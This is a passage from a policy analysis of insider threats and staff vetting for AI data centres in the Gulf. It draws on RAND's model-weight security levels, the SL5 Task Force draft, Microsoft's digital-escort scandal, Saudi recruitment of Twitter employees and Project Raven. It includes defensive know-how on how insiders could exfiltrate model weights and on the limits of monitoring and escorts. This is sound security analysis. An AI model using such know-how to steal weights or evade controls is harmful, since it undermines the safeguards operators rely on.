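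Lonetree met every requirement that supporters of American-only staffing usually propose: citizenship, government vetting and military discipline. The KGB then recruited him while he was living in a country where it could arrange whom he met. The embassy's controls did not catch him, and he confessed to an American intelligence officer in December 1986, after a transfer to Vienna.

Lonetree was one of thousands of Marines who have guarded embassies, so his case doesn't show that citizenship and clearance requirements are worthless. They may well have kept out other people the KGB could have recruited more easily. But an American technician on a two-year posting to Abu Dhabi would face some of the same pressures as Lonetree, with less supervision after work, and a check completed before departure would reveal nothing about those pressures. Regular interviews, short postings and a safe way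 to report an awkward approach would address that risk more directly than a passport requirement.

### What an AI campus could copy

An embassy has legal protection that a company cannot get. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country's police may not enter an embassy without the ambassador's consent, but they can enter a commercial campus whenever local law allows it. Embassies also have government money and a steady supply of cleared staff, which an AI company does not have by default. An embassy still depends on the host country to some extent, because the host can expel a diplomat without giving a reason.

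Many of the working practices need no diplomatic status, and a company could write them into its lease and its contracts with suppliers.

| Embassy practice | What a contract could require | Main obstacle in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Local guards outside, Americans at the core | Guard-company badges that open the gate but not the data halls | Saudi law might treat an American at an inner door as a guard |
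| Cleared observers during construction | Operator's inspectors present whenever contractors lay cables or close walls | The building's owner has to agree before work starts |
| Random buying and sealed transport | Sealed shipments of servers; ordinary parts bought without notice | Customs officers may open the shipments |
| Escorts for uncleared workers | No cleaner or vendor alone in a data hall | Cost; the escorts may need host passes |
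| American supervision of local guards | Operator's own security manager sets procedures and audits the guards | The guards must also obey the police who license them |

The rules on badges and escorts are probably the best value, because they limit what guards and cleaners can do whatever their nationality. They also fit Saudi law. A Saudi security company could guard the outer gate, as the law requires, while the operator used its software to control which badges opened the data halls.

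Construction inspection is harder to add later, because an operator that leases a finished hall can search it for hidden devices but cannot watch it being built. For future buildings, the operator could recruit former construction surveillance technicians, whose training would still be useful without an active clearance.

A contract cannot stop the host state from ordering a guard to open a door. Embassy staff can refuse entry and rely on diplomatic law, but a Saudi guard who refused a lawful police order could lose his licence or go to prison. An operator that wants to protect model weights from the host state has to make them unreadable even to someone who gets inside.

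## What security standards for model weights ask of staff

The two most detailed security standards for model weights recommend that companies check their staff, keep the access list short and have two people carry out each sensitive task together. Neither requires staff to be American or to hold a security clearance. Both also call for hardware that would stop most on-site workers from reading the weights, but chip makers don't yet sell all of it.

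### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and adds defences against a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of employees; access logs; basic training |
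| 2 | Professional opportunists | Regular training; fake phishing emails as a test; a log of data-centre visitors |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access; limits on their number; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | No third parties near the weights; integrity tests; closer monitoring of those with direct access |
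| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system; armed guards; personal protection for key staff |

At level 3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limits in the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

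The number of people matters because several could pool what they take. If the useful part of a model has size *S*, each person may take out *q* a month and *k* people conspire, the theft takes:

*t* = *S* / (*k* × *q*)

RAND suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte a month and limiting the number of such accounts to, for example, 50. One person would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief may not need a full-precision copy. At a tenth of the size, the 50 would need two months.

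At RAND's level 3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the full weights. These rules restrain administrators and engineers, but they don't stop a technician from removing a drive. At level 4, guards and electronic systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected machines without further approval.

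Several of these rules would be awkward to apply in the Gulf. At level 3, RAND recommends that the AI company or a high-end security firm handle physical security, rather than the building's owner. If Khazna guards the data halls at Stargate UAE, the site would not meet that level.

Level 4 bars third parties from the "protected setup", which can be a single device or a whole data centre. If an operator defined the setup as the whole data centre, it could not use contractors as technicians or cleaners, whatever their nationality. It would have to employ these workers itself, and in Saudi Arabia they would then count towards its own Nitaqat quota. If it instead defined each server as a protected setup, it could use contractors as cleaners, but not for work that involves opening the servers.

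The armed guards at level 5 could also conflict with Abu Dhabi's limits on weapons.

### Why the standards don't ask for citizenship

RAND comes closest to requiring clearances at level 5, where it asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. It refers companies to the US government's building specifications for secure rooms but says the rooms do not need government accreditation. At level 4 it asks for a programme comparable to the US military's programme for judging the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

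RAND doesn't explain why it left out citizenship and clearances. But it limited its recommendations to steps AI companies can take themselves, and a company cannot grant a clearance.

RAND's estimates of how often attacks succeed also give a reason to doubt a citizenship rule, which mainly makes it harder for an attacker to plant a recruit. Its experts gave a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting the weights through bribery, and the same range for extortion. They gave it at most a 20 percent chance of getting its own candidate hired. For the most capable states, they put all three methods above 80 percent. These are rough averages of opinion, but they suggest that the greater danger is often an honest recruit who is later bribed or extorted.

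The Security Level 5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has tried to turn RAND's top level into a working standard. Its members include data-centre operators, chip suppliers and decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to.

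The task force's March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires escorts for everyone below the top of its five staff tiers and two authorised people in the protected halls at all times. At least one top-tier person must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. The company rechecks its top tier less often than RAND's interval of six months, but monitors them intensively between checks.

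The draft also sets obligations that continue after hiring. From the third tier, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff in the fourth tier must also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth must accept restrictions after leaving the company. The rule on foreign contacts would need rewriting for the Gulf. An Indian technician in Abu Dhabi would have to report his family and most of his neighbours, and the useful reports would be hard to find among the rest.

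Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. This is probably the most important gap in the draft for a campus where most technicians will be third-country nationals.

### Government help with vetting

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the draft's screening rule, gives companies two ways to screen people with unescorted access to the weights. A company can use the task force's tiers, or it can partner with the government and rely on official investigations. According to the text, which appears to be a working copy, the government route gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also proposes a national programme that would include personnel security.

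The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum mentions improving security at "our Nation's data centers", but it does not specify whether agencies would vet workers at an American company's site abroad.

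Government help with vetting could matter even for administrators who stay in the United States. In California, an employer that uses an outside investigator must tell applicants what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. If the government ran the check, it could keep the sensitive details to itself and give the company only a recommendation.

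When vetting a technician hired in Abu Dhabi, US agencies could also search their own intelligence files, but they too would depend on foreign records for much of his past.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic has outlined more than 100 security controls but has published few details about staff. It introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says these include two-person approval for access to model weights and are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. A fuller report from Anthropic also describes limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

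Anthropic's policy at the time made an exception for "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had continuing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, so the exception would have covered a bribed cluster administrator.

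Anthropic has since tightened the policy. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 requires protection against insiders. Version 3 also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4.

It is harder to tell how far such policies cover a partner's employees. The LessWrong post argued that "insiders" could not sensibly include staff at Amazon or Google, whose clouds Anthropic uses. If so, the insider exception did not cover those employees, and Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage could apply to them. A Gulf campus would raise the same question about the landlord's guards and the contractor's technicians.

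OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more capable. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends a minimum RAND security level for several dangerous capabilities. Neither framework appears to set a nationality rule or specify who may service the machines at a partner's site abroad.

In the stricter standard, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO for their help. They add that the thanks do not imply endorsement, so the acknowledgment is not evidence that any of the three companies will adopt the draft's staff tiers.

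### How technical design changes what staff can reach

An operator can reduce the number of people it has to trust by changing the machines or moving the work. The table shows the effect of five such measures, assuming each works as intended.

| Measure | Who loses access | Who keeps some |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with the keys held in the United States | Anyone at the campus with a stolen drive or backup | Key administrators; anyone who can read a running machine |
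| Hardware that protects data in use | Cluster administrators who control only the host machine | Technicians and vendors' engineers able to attack the chip itself |
| Administration from the United States | Local staff, who no longer need powerful logins | Remote administrators; technicians who follow their instructions |
| Sealed, shielded racks | Cleaners, guards and power staff near the machines | Technicians authorised to open a rack |
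| Destruction of failed drives on site | Couriers, warehouse staff and disposal firms | The technician who removes the drive and whoever destroys it |

Keeping the decryption keys abroad mainly protects machines that are switched off. When a server starts, its accelerator can use remote attestation to prove to a key server in the United States that it is a genuine chip running approved software. The key server then releases the key, and the accelerator decrypts the weights. From that point, the weights are only as safe as the running chip. The campus also depends on its connection to the key server, so a server that restarts during an outage may be unable to reload the model.

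Confidential computing doesn't rule out a skilled technician, because commercial suppliers still exclude physical attacks, as they did when RAND reported in 2024.

An administrator might also exploit the software by combining permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft suggests having the chip check the order of operations, or joining them into larger blocks that the company has already verified.

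RAND proposed a more radical design, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model but be unable to output the weights. Administrators and technicians could then operate or replace the device without being able to copy its contents. RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

Moving administrators to the United States is hard to reconcile with RAND's highest security level, level 5, which allows outside connections to the isolated network only for uses critical to production and calls for all other work to be done locally and in person. A company that followed this in the Gulf would have to put administrators back on the campus, where hiring quotas could apply to them. Alternatively, it could keep its most valuable models in the United States. Thiergart and colleagues do allow remote offices, connected through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but they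 are unsure whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a capable state.

Shielded racks address a narrower danger, that someone nearby could pick up the machines' radio emissions. The draft standard calls for racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Opening a rack's door defeats the shielding, so the operator would still need to control who opens it and log each opening.

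Destroying drives is cheaper and needs no new technology. An operator can have two people check each failed drive's serial number against the inventory and watch it go into a shredder. This keeps drives from disappearing on the way to a disposal firm and gives some protection if an attacker later obtains an old encryption key.

### Whether design can replace nationality tests

Just Security reports that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It argues for screening people by their contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for more sensitive access. US export rules already allow this kind of screening for some foreign employees.

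Nationality rules can be very disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic barred its foreign employees from both models and suspended them worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

This is a strong argument against excluding foreign researchers, whose skills are scarce, but a weaker one against excluding foreign technicians, because a company can train an American to replace a drive. In the Gulf, the better argument is that nationality rules conflict with local law and hiring quotas, while good hardware protects the weights from technicians of any nationality.

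Supporters of nationality tests can reply that the hardware isn't ready. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Hardware also can't protect some kinds of knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. This is a reason to vet researchers and some administrators closely, though a campus technician has little need to learn such techniques.

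The strictest designs also fit badly with a campus that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company using AI to automate its own research on a network with no outside connections. RAND's level 4 allows connections but limits the data that can leave, for example to 5 percent of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (roughly 300 words of plain text) a second. If the limit covered a whole campus, a commercial service would exceed it almost at once. Applying it separately to each group of servers would help, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were practical.

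Until better hardware is available, people with long physical access remain a risk. Unlike an escorted visitor, who has only minutes, a technician who works in the same hall for a year can learn the routines, wait for a night when the cameras fail, and return to a machine several times.

Someone therefore still has to judge the people in these posts, and citizenship is a poor substitute for that judgement. US investigators can usually check an American's past more easily than that of someone who has lived in several other countries. But an operator could get much of the same benefit by choosing technicians of any nationality whose work history it can confirm, and by pairing them so that no single government could easily pressure both.

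Staff will still need such checks after the first Gulf campuses are built. Chip makers have to build the security features that the task force wants into a chip before they finalise its design, and Thiergart and colleagues expect that to take years. Operators cannot add those features to installed chips, so the technicians who service today's servers will need vetting and supervision for as long as those servers run valuable models.

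## Microsoft's digital escorts and the limits of US-only administration

For nearly a decade, engineers abroad, including some in China, helped Microsoft maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the foreign engineers' commands but often could not judge what the commands did. A Gulf campus could have the same problem if its operator gives the administrator accounts to Americans while other people hold much of the practical knowledge.

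### Who may run a US government cloud

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a separate service called GovCloud for US agencies and their contractors. Only AWS staff who are US citizens administer it, over the network and inside the buildings. The reseller Mission Cloud's published terms extend this limit to AWS's contractors. Customers need only be US persons, according to AWS, so a green card holder can store data in GovCloud but cannot administer the service for AWS.

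The Defense Department's IT agency, DISA, sets out the department's rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which it has since revised several times. The guide sorts data into "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations, and level 6 covers classified data. While Microsoft used digital escorts, the department required anyone handling data at levels 4 and 5 to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident.

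The current version, dated 30 June 2026, adds a government background check. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells help with these assessments, reports that everyone with access to systems at levels 4 to 6 now needs a "Tier 3" investigation, which is also used for secret clearances. The guide counts all of these people as administrators, so the check can apply to on-call engineers and vendors' support staff. Level 6 also requires US citizenship and eligibility for classified access.

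None of these rules applies to a commercial model in Abu Dhabi unless a US agency brings protected work there, but an AI company could adopt them as company policy.

### How digital escorting worked

Microsoft had large engineering teams in India, China and the European Union, but the Defense Department's citizenship rule kept most of them off the department's systems. Defense officials raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with them, told the news outlet ProPublica that this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government, and described escorts as "the path of least resistance".

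ProPublica revealed the escort system in July 2025. An engineer abroad took on a support request, and an escort in the United States picked up the same request and joined the engineer by video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system with limited inspection.

Microsoft began using escorts around 2016 and hired them through contractors. In January 2025 one contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year full time. The main requirement was a secret clearance, and specific technical skills were only preferred. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts, many of them former military personnel, handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing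 isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, escorts received specific training, and an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for signs of danger. Insight Global said it assessed applicants' technical skills. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, said audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who also worked on it, acknowledged that escorts would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, though he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

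There is no public evidence that any of the engineers abused the arrangement, but this is only mildly reassuring because the escorts were poorly equipped to detect abuse.

Some insiders had complained, including Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor who took his concerns to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, then closed the case that August and referred it to management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, a DISA spokesman at first could not find anyone who had heard of them. The agency later said that experts under escort only "offer guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators who perform tasks". This accurately describes who typed the commands, but an administrator who cannot evaluate a recommendation must follow or refuse it without understanding it.

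Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts. But ProPublica later found that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor", according to ProPublica. An AI company negotiating with a Gulf operator could make the same mistake if it asks only who holds the administrator accounts. It may get a truthful answer that leaves out the people who decide what those administrators type.

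### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems, ProPublica reported. In August 2025, according to ProPublica, he sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether its engineers in China had compromised national security. He also ordered an outside audit.

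The rule that followed in September was narrower than Hegseth's statement. It allowed staff from "non-adversarial countries" to keep working under escort, so an engineer in India could continue. Escorts had to be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology" concerned, according to ProPublica. Companies had to log each command, along with the identity and country of origin of both the escort and the person escorted.

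Congress enacted a ban in December 2025, but accounts differ on whether it applies by citizenship or by location. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), written before the president signed the bill, describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even under American supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under GovWin's description but not under Nextgov's. Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, an earlier House proposal, used citizenship, which lends GovWin's account some support, but a company would need to check the enacted text.

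The June 2026 guide may have ended digital escorting for foreign engineers. One consultancy, InfusionPoints, interprets it as allowing escorts for cleaners, delivery workers and others without electronic access, but not as a way around the requirements for people who run commands or give technical support. InfusionPoints also notes that a company can list staff who lack the new investigation in a remediation plan and ask officials to approve interim access, so the change may take time to reach every support team.

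The findings of Hegseth's investigation and audit do not appear to be public. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about their status in December 2025.

### The gap between credential and skill

US guidelines from NIST for maintenance inside government offices already recommended that escorts for uncleared or foreign technicians be cleared, authorised and technically qualified. Microsoft's system reliably met the requirement for clearances, which an employer can verify from a record. Technical qualification is harder to check, and technically qualified escorts are more expensive to hire.

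Suppose an escort is honest with probability *h*, recognises a harmful command with probability *r*, and can stop it in time with probability *s*. If the three are independent, the chance of stopping the command is:

*P* = *h* × *r* × *s*

A clearance is meant to raise *h*. In an invented example, an escort always acts in time (*s* = 1) but recognises only one harmful command in ten (*r* = 0.1). Better vetting that raises *h* from 95 to 99 percent increases the chance of stopping a harmful command from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. Training that raises *r* to 0.5, with no better vetting, increases it to 47.5 percent. Vetting will add little wherever the escort rarely understands the work.

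Even an unskilled escort has some use. Erickson said the escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and that their presence provided "a recording and a witness". Being recorded and watched can deter an engineer who expects investigators to read the log later. It protects model weights much less, because investigators cannot undo a theft once a copy has left the site.

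A skilled escort can supervise an engineer who knows more, because checking a repair usually takes less knowledge than devising one. A competent administrator can often see that a command copies files to an outside address without knowing how to fix the original fault. Subtle sabotage could still fool that administrator, so skilled escorts reduce the risk without removing it. Requiring escorts to know as much as the engineers would be difficult, since Microsoft used foreign engineers partly because only the people who worked on a service knew how to repair it, and an escort with that knowledge could often do the job alone.

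Crowley argued that the government already accepted software from other suppliers without knowing whether only US citizens had written it. That is a fair objection to treating citizens-only administration as complete protection. But suppliers can test software before customers install it, while a command sent during a support call may take effect on a live system immediately.

### The same gap on a Gulf campus

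An American administrator in Texas might have the login for a server at Stargate UAE that only a technician in Abu Dhabi can physically see. Suppose the server drops off the network. The technician reports a failed network card and asks the administrator to suspend the tamper alarm so that he can open the case. The administrator has the authority to do this but can't tell whether the card has really failed. If the technician is lying, a trusted American has let him open the server unsupervised.

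The operator can make the administrator less dependent on the technician's word. A camera at the rack can show the work, and software can compare the new part's serial number with the inventory. The best safeguard is for the administrator to shut the server down and confirm that the weights are no longer in its memory before anyone opens it. The technician could still plant a device, so the operator should also check the hardware before loading the weights again.

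Hiring quotas could produce the opposite arrangement, in which an operator in Saudi Arabia employs Saudi cluster administrators and posts an American to watch them. If the operator chose the American for a military background and an old clearance, the Saudi administrators would have both the login and the knowledge, while the American could only watch the screen. A second, independent administrator who did the same work would be a better check, whatever their nationality.

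It would be difficult to find Americans who have the right skills, can pass deep vetting and will live in the Gulf, and the operator could not simply sponsor them for clearances to guard commercial weights. It would therefore make sense to save the most skilled escorts for the tasks that need them.

| Task under escort | What the escort must be able to judge | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a data hall | Whether the cleaner plugs in, removes or photographs anything | Any attentive employee with a short briefing |
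| Replacing a drive | Whether it is the drive in the work order, and where the old one goes | A trained technician with the inventory |
| Updating a machine's low-level software | Whether the file is the version the operator tested, and what the vendor's laptop can read | A hardware engineer |
| Running a script on the cluster | What each line does, which data and accounts it reaches, and how to undo it | An administrator of the same system |

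In every case the escort also needs the authority to stop the work and an employer that won't punish a false alarm. An escort paid $18 an hour may hesitate to interrupt a senior engineer during an outage. The operator can make this easier by having qualified staff review scripts in advance, so the escort only has to confirm the engineer is running the approved version. If there is no approved script in an emergency, the operator has to choose between a longer outage and a riskier repair.

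Oracle, one of the two companies due to operate Stargate UAE, did not respond when ProPublica asked whether it used digital escorts for US government work. AWS and Google declined to comment on the record.

### When US law forbids citizens-only hiring

An American company cannot avoid these problems simply by reserving every administrator's job for US citizens. Federal immigration law bars employers with more than three staff from rejecting protected workers because of their citizenship status. These workers include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently got green cards. Employers may restrict jobs to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the attorney general finds the restriction essential for doing business with a government agency.

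A private contract does not create that exception. If an AI company asked its cloud provider for a citizens-only team in Texas, the provider could break the law by agreeing. Restricting the team to "US persons", as export law defines them, is usually safer because that category covers nearly all the workers the statute protects.

Companies have misread export law on this point. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay a civil penalty of $132,000 after the Justice Department found that it had limited a document-review project to US citizens with no other nationality. The firm wrongly believed that the arms-export rules required this. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in a case about unnecessary demands for permanent residents' foreign passports during export-compliance checks.

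The ban on citizenship discrimination probably does not apply to jobs in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. The statute has no provision on work abroad, and US courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court applied that presumption to the main federal law on job discrimination and ruled against a Lebanese-born American who had worked in Saudi Arabia and sued the Arabian American Oil Company. Congress amended that law the same year to protect US citizens who work abroad for American-controlled companies, except where complying would break local law. It made no similar change to the ban on citizenship discrimination.

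An operator that moves its administrators to the United States to escape Gulf hiring quotas therefore brings those jobs under the American ban. The technicians' jobs that stay in the Gulf are probably outside the ban, but the operator has to follow the host state's hiring rules there. American job-discrimination law still protects some of the people the operator might send. For a post in Abu Dhabi, the operator could probably reject a green card holder for not being a citizen, but a US citizen rejected because she was born in China could have a claim for national-origin discrimination.

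## Gulf recruitment of Twitter employees and former US intelligence staff

An operator that moves its administrators to the United States can still lose data to a Gulf government. In 2014 and 2015, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, cultivated two employees at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters, a Saudi engineer and an American colleague. In the same decade, Americans who had worked for US intelligence agencies took jobs in Abu Dhabi and hacked phones for the UAE government. A rule reserving jobs for US citizens would have excluded the Saudi engineer but not his American colleague.

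### How the Saudis approached two Twitter employees

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. His job included dealing with Saudi officials, because half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of them was Bader Binasaker, the prince's "right-hand-man", according to the appeals court opinion reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

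Binasaker began with ordinary requests, such as verifying the prince's account. In December 2014 he met Abouammo in London and gave him a watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an account whose anonymous owner accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo looked up the account's private details, and he did so on six more days over the next ten weeks.

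In February 2015 Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Binasaker made two more payments of $100,000 each after Abouammo left Twitter that May. The payments totaled $300,000, about eight years' pay for one of Microsoft's digital escorts.

Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who kept Twitter's service running as a site reliability engineer. Alzabarah had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), and Twitter sponsored his work visa. In February 2015 he had dinner with Ahmed Almutairi, whose Saudi marketing company worked for the royal family. In May he flew to Washington to meet Binasaker and flew back less than 12 hours later.

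The complaint alleges that Alzabarah began looking up users within a week of that trip. By November he had viewed the private data of more than 6,000 accounts, about 5,500 of them on one day in June. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of the users. On 6 June he viewed four accounts, and about five hours later Binasaker saved a note describing the same four people, including one user's latest login time.

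Abouammo argued on appeal that running the prince's charitable foundation did not make Binasaker a foreign official. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the evidence showed that Abouammo had agreed to work under the Saudi government's direction. An AI company that asks its staff to report contacts with "foreign officials" could miss an approach from someone like Binasaker, so it would do better to ask staff to report any unusual interest in their access.

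### Why an engineer's routine access was enough

Both men could look up users' personal information without breaking into anything. A Twitter tool called Profile Viewer showed them a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which indicates where someone connects to the internet. Alzabarah could also see which devices a person used and a log of everything that person did on the platform.

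Sources differ on whether Abouammo needed the tool. The trial judge wrote that Twitter gave it to partnership managers so they could assess verification requests and complaints. The criminal complaint says that neither man's duties required private user data, and that Alzabarah may have kept an old permission. Twitter had rules against sharing such data and against keeping gifts worth more than $100, but the software let both men look up users without a good reason.

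The stolen information also took up very little space. An email address and a phone number fit in 100 bytes. RAND's suggested limit of one gigabyte a month per researcher would slow the theft of model weights, but it would let through ten million such pairs, so it can't protect a dissident's identity. A Gulf campus that runs a chatbot may hold equally sensitive information in its users' conversations, and an administrator who can search them could do similar harm without accessing the weights.

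An automatic alarm could easily have caught 5,500 lookups in a day, but Abouammo's few lookups would have been much harder to distinguish from normal work. Twitter could have restrained both men, whatever their citizenship, by requiring employees to link each lookup to an open request and having someone else check a sample.

Twitter kept records of the lookups, which prosecutors used at the trial. It tightened access after December 2015, according to the complaint. But Peiter Zatko, Twitter's security chief from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data.

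### Alzabarah's flight and Abouammo's appeals

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted looking at the accounts but said he had done so out of curiosity. The company suspended him and took his laptop. That night the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles spoke to him by phone, and at about seven the next morning he left for Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email from the plane and later worked for Binasaker's foundation. US prosecutors charged him and Almutairi, but neither has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

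FBI agents interviewed Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that Binasaker had paid him for consulting, and while they waited, he went upstairs and made a false invoice to support the story. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on the data, but found considerable circumstantial evidence that he had.

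The trial court sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. In December 2024 the appeals court upheld his convictions but ordered a new sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). He left prison in June 2025, the month he was due to be resentenced.

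On 11 June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo's conviction for the false invoice. He had made the invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried that charge there (Star-Telegram, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling left his other five convictions in place. The court sent the case back to the appeals court (Supreme Court, *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States*, 2026).

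### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking operation for the UAE government, staffed partly by former US intelligence employees. Reuters revealed it in January 2019. An American contractor, CyberPoint, ran it at first, and around 2016 the UAE moved it to an Emirati company called DarkMatter. The Americans could join DarkMatter or go home, and several joined.

In September 2021 three former DarkMatter managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, reached an agreement with the Justice Department. All three had worked for US intelligence agencies or the military. They admitted providing hacking services to the UAE without the licence that US arms-export rules require, despite several warnings that they needed one. They had supervised the creation of tools that could take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

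The department agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. They paid penalties totalling $1.685 million, gave up any security clearances and accepted a lifetime ban on new US ones. They also accepted limits on future work, including a ban on jobs that involve hacking.

| Person | Citizenship | Job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo | US | Partnerships manager at Twitter | Prison; five convictions stand |
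| Ali Alzabarah | Saudi | Engineer at Twitter | Charged; never tried |
| Marc Baier | US | Manager at DarkMatter | $750,000 penalty; no conviction |
| Ryan Adams | US | Manager at DarkMatter | $600,000 penalty; no conviction |
| Daniel Gericke | Formerly US | Manager at DarkMatter | $335,000 penalty; no conviction |

Loujain AlHathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, has sued DarkMatter and the three men, accusing them of hacking her iPhone to track her. EFF, a digital-rights group that represents her, describes the case on its page *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022).

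The background checks behind a US clearance, even if accurate at the time, could not predict what people would do years later for a foreign employer that paid well. Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who joined Raven in 2014, told Reuters she had understood that the project had US approval. She objected when she found that it was targeting Americans. Some staff may never have made one clear decision to serve a foreign state, because their employer changed while much of their daily work stayed the same.

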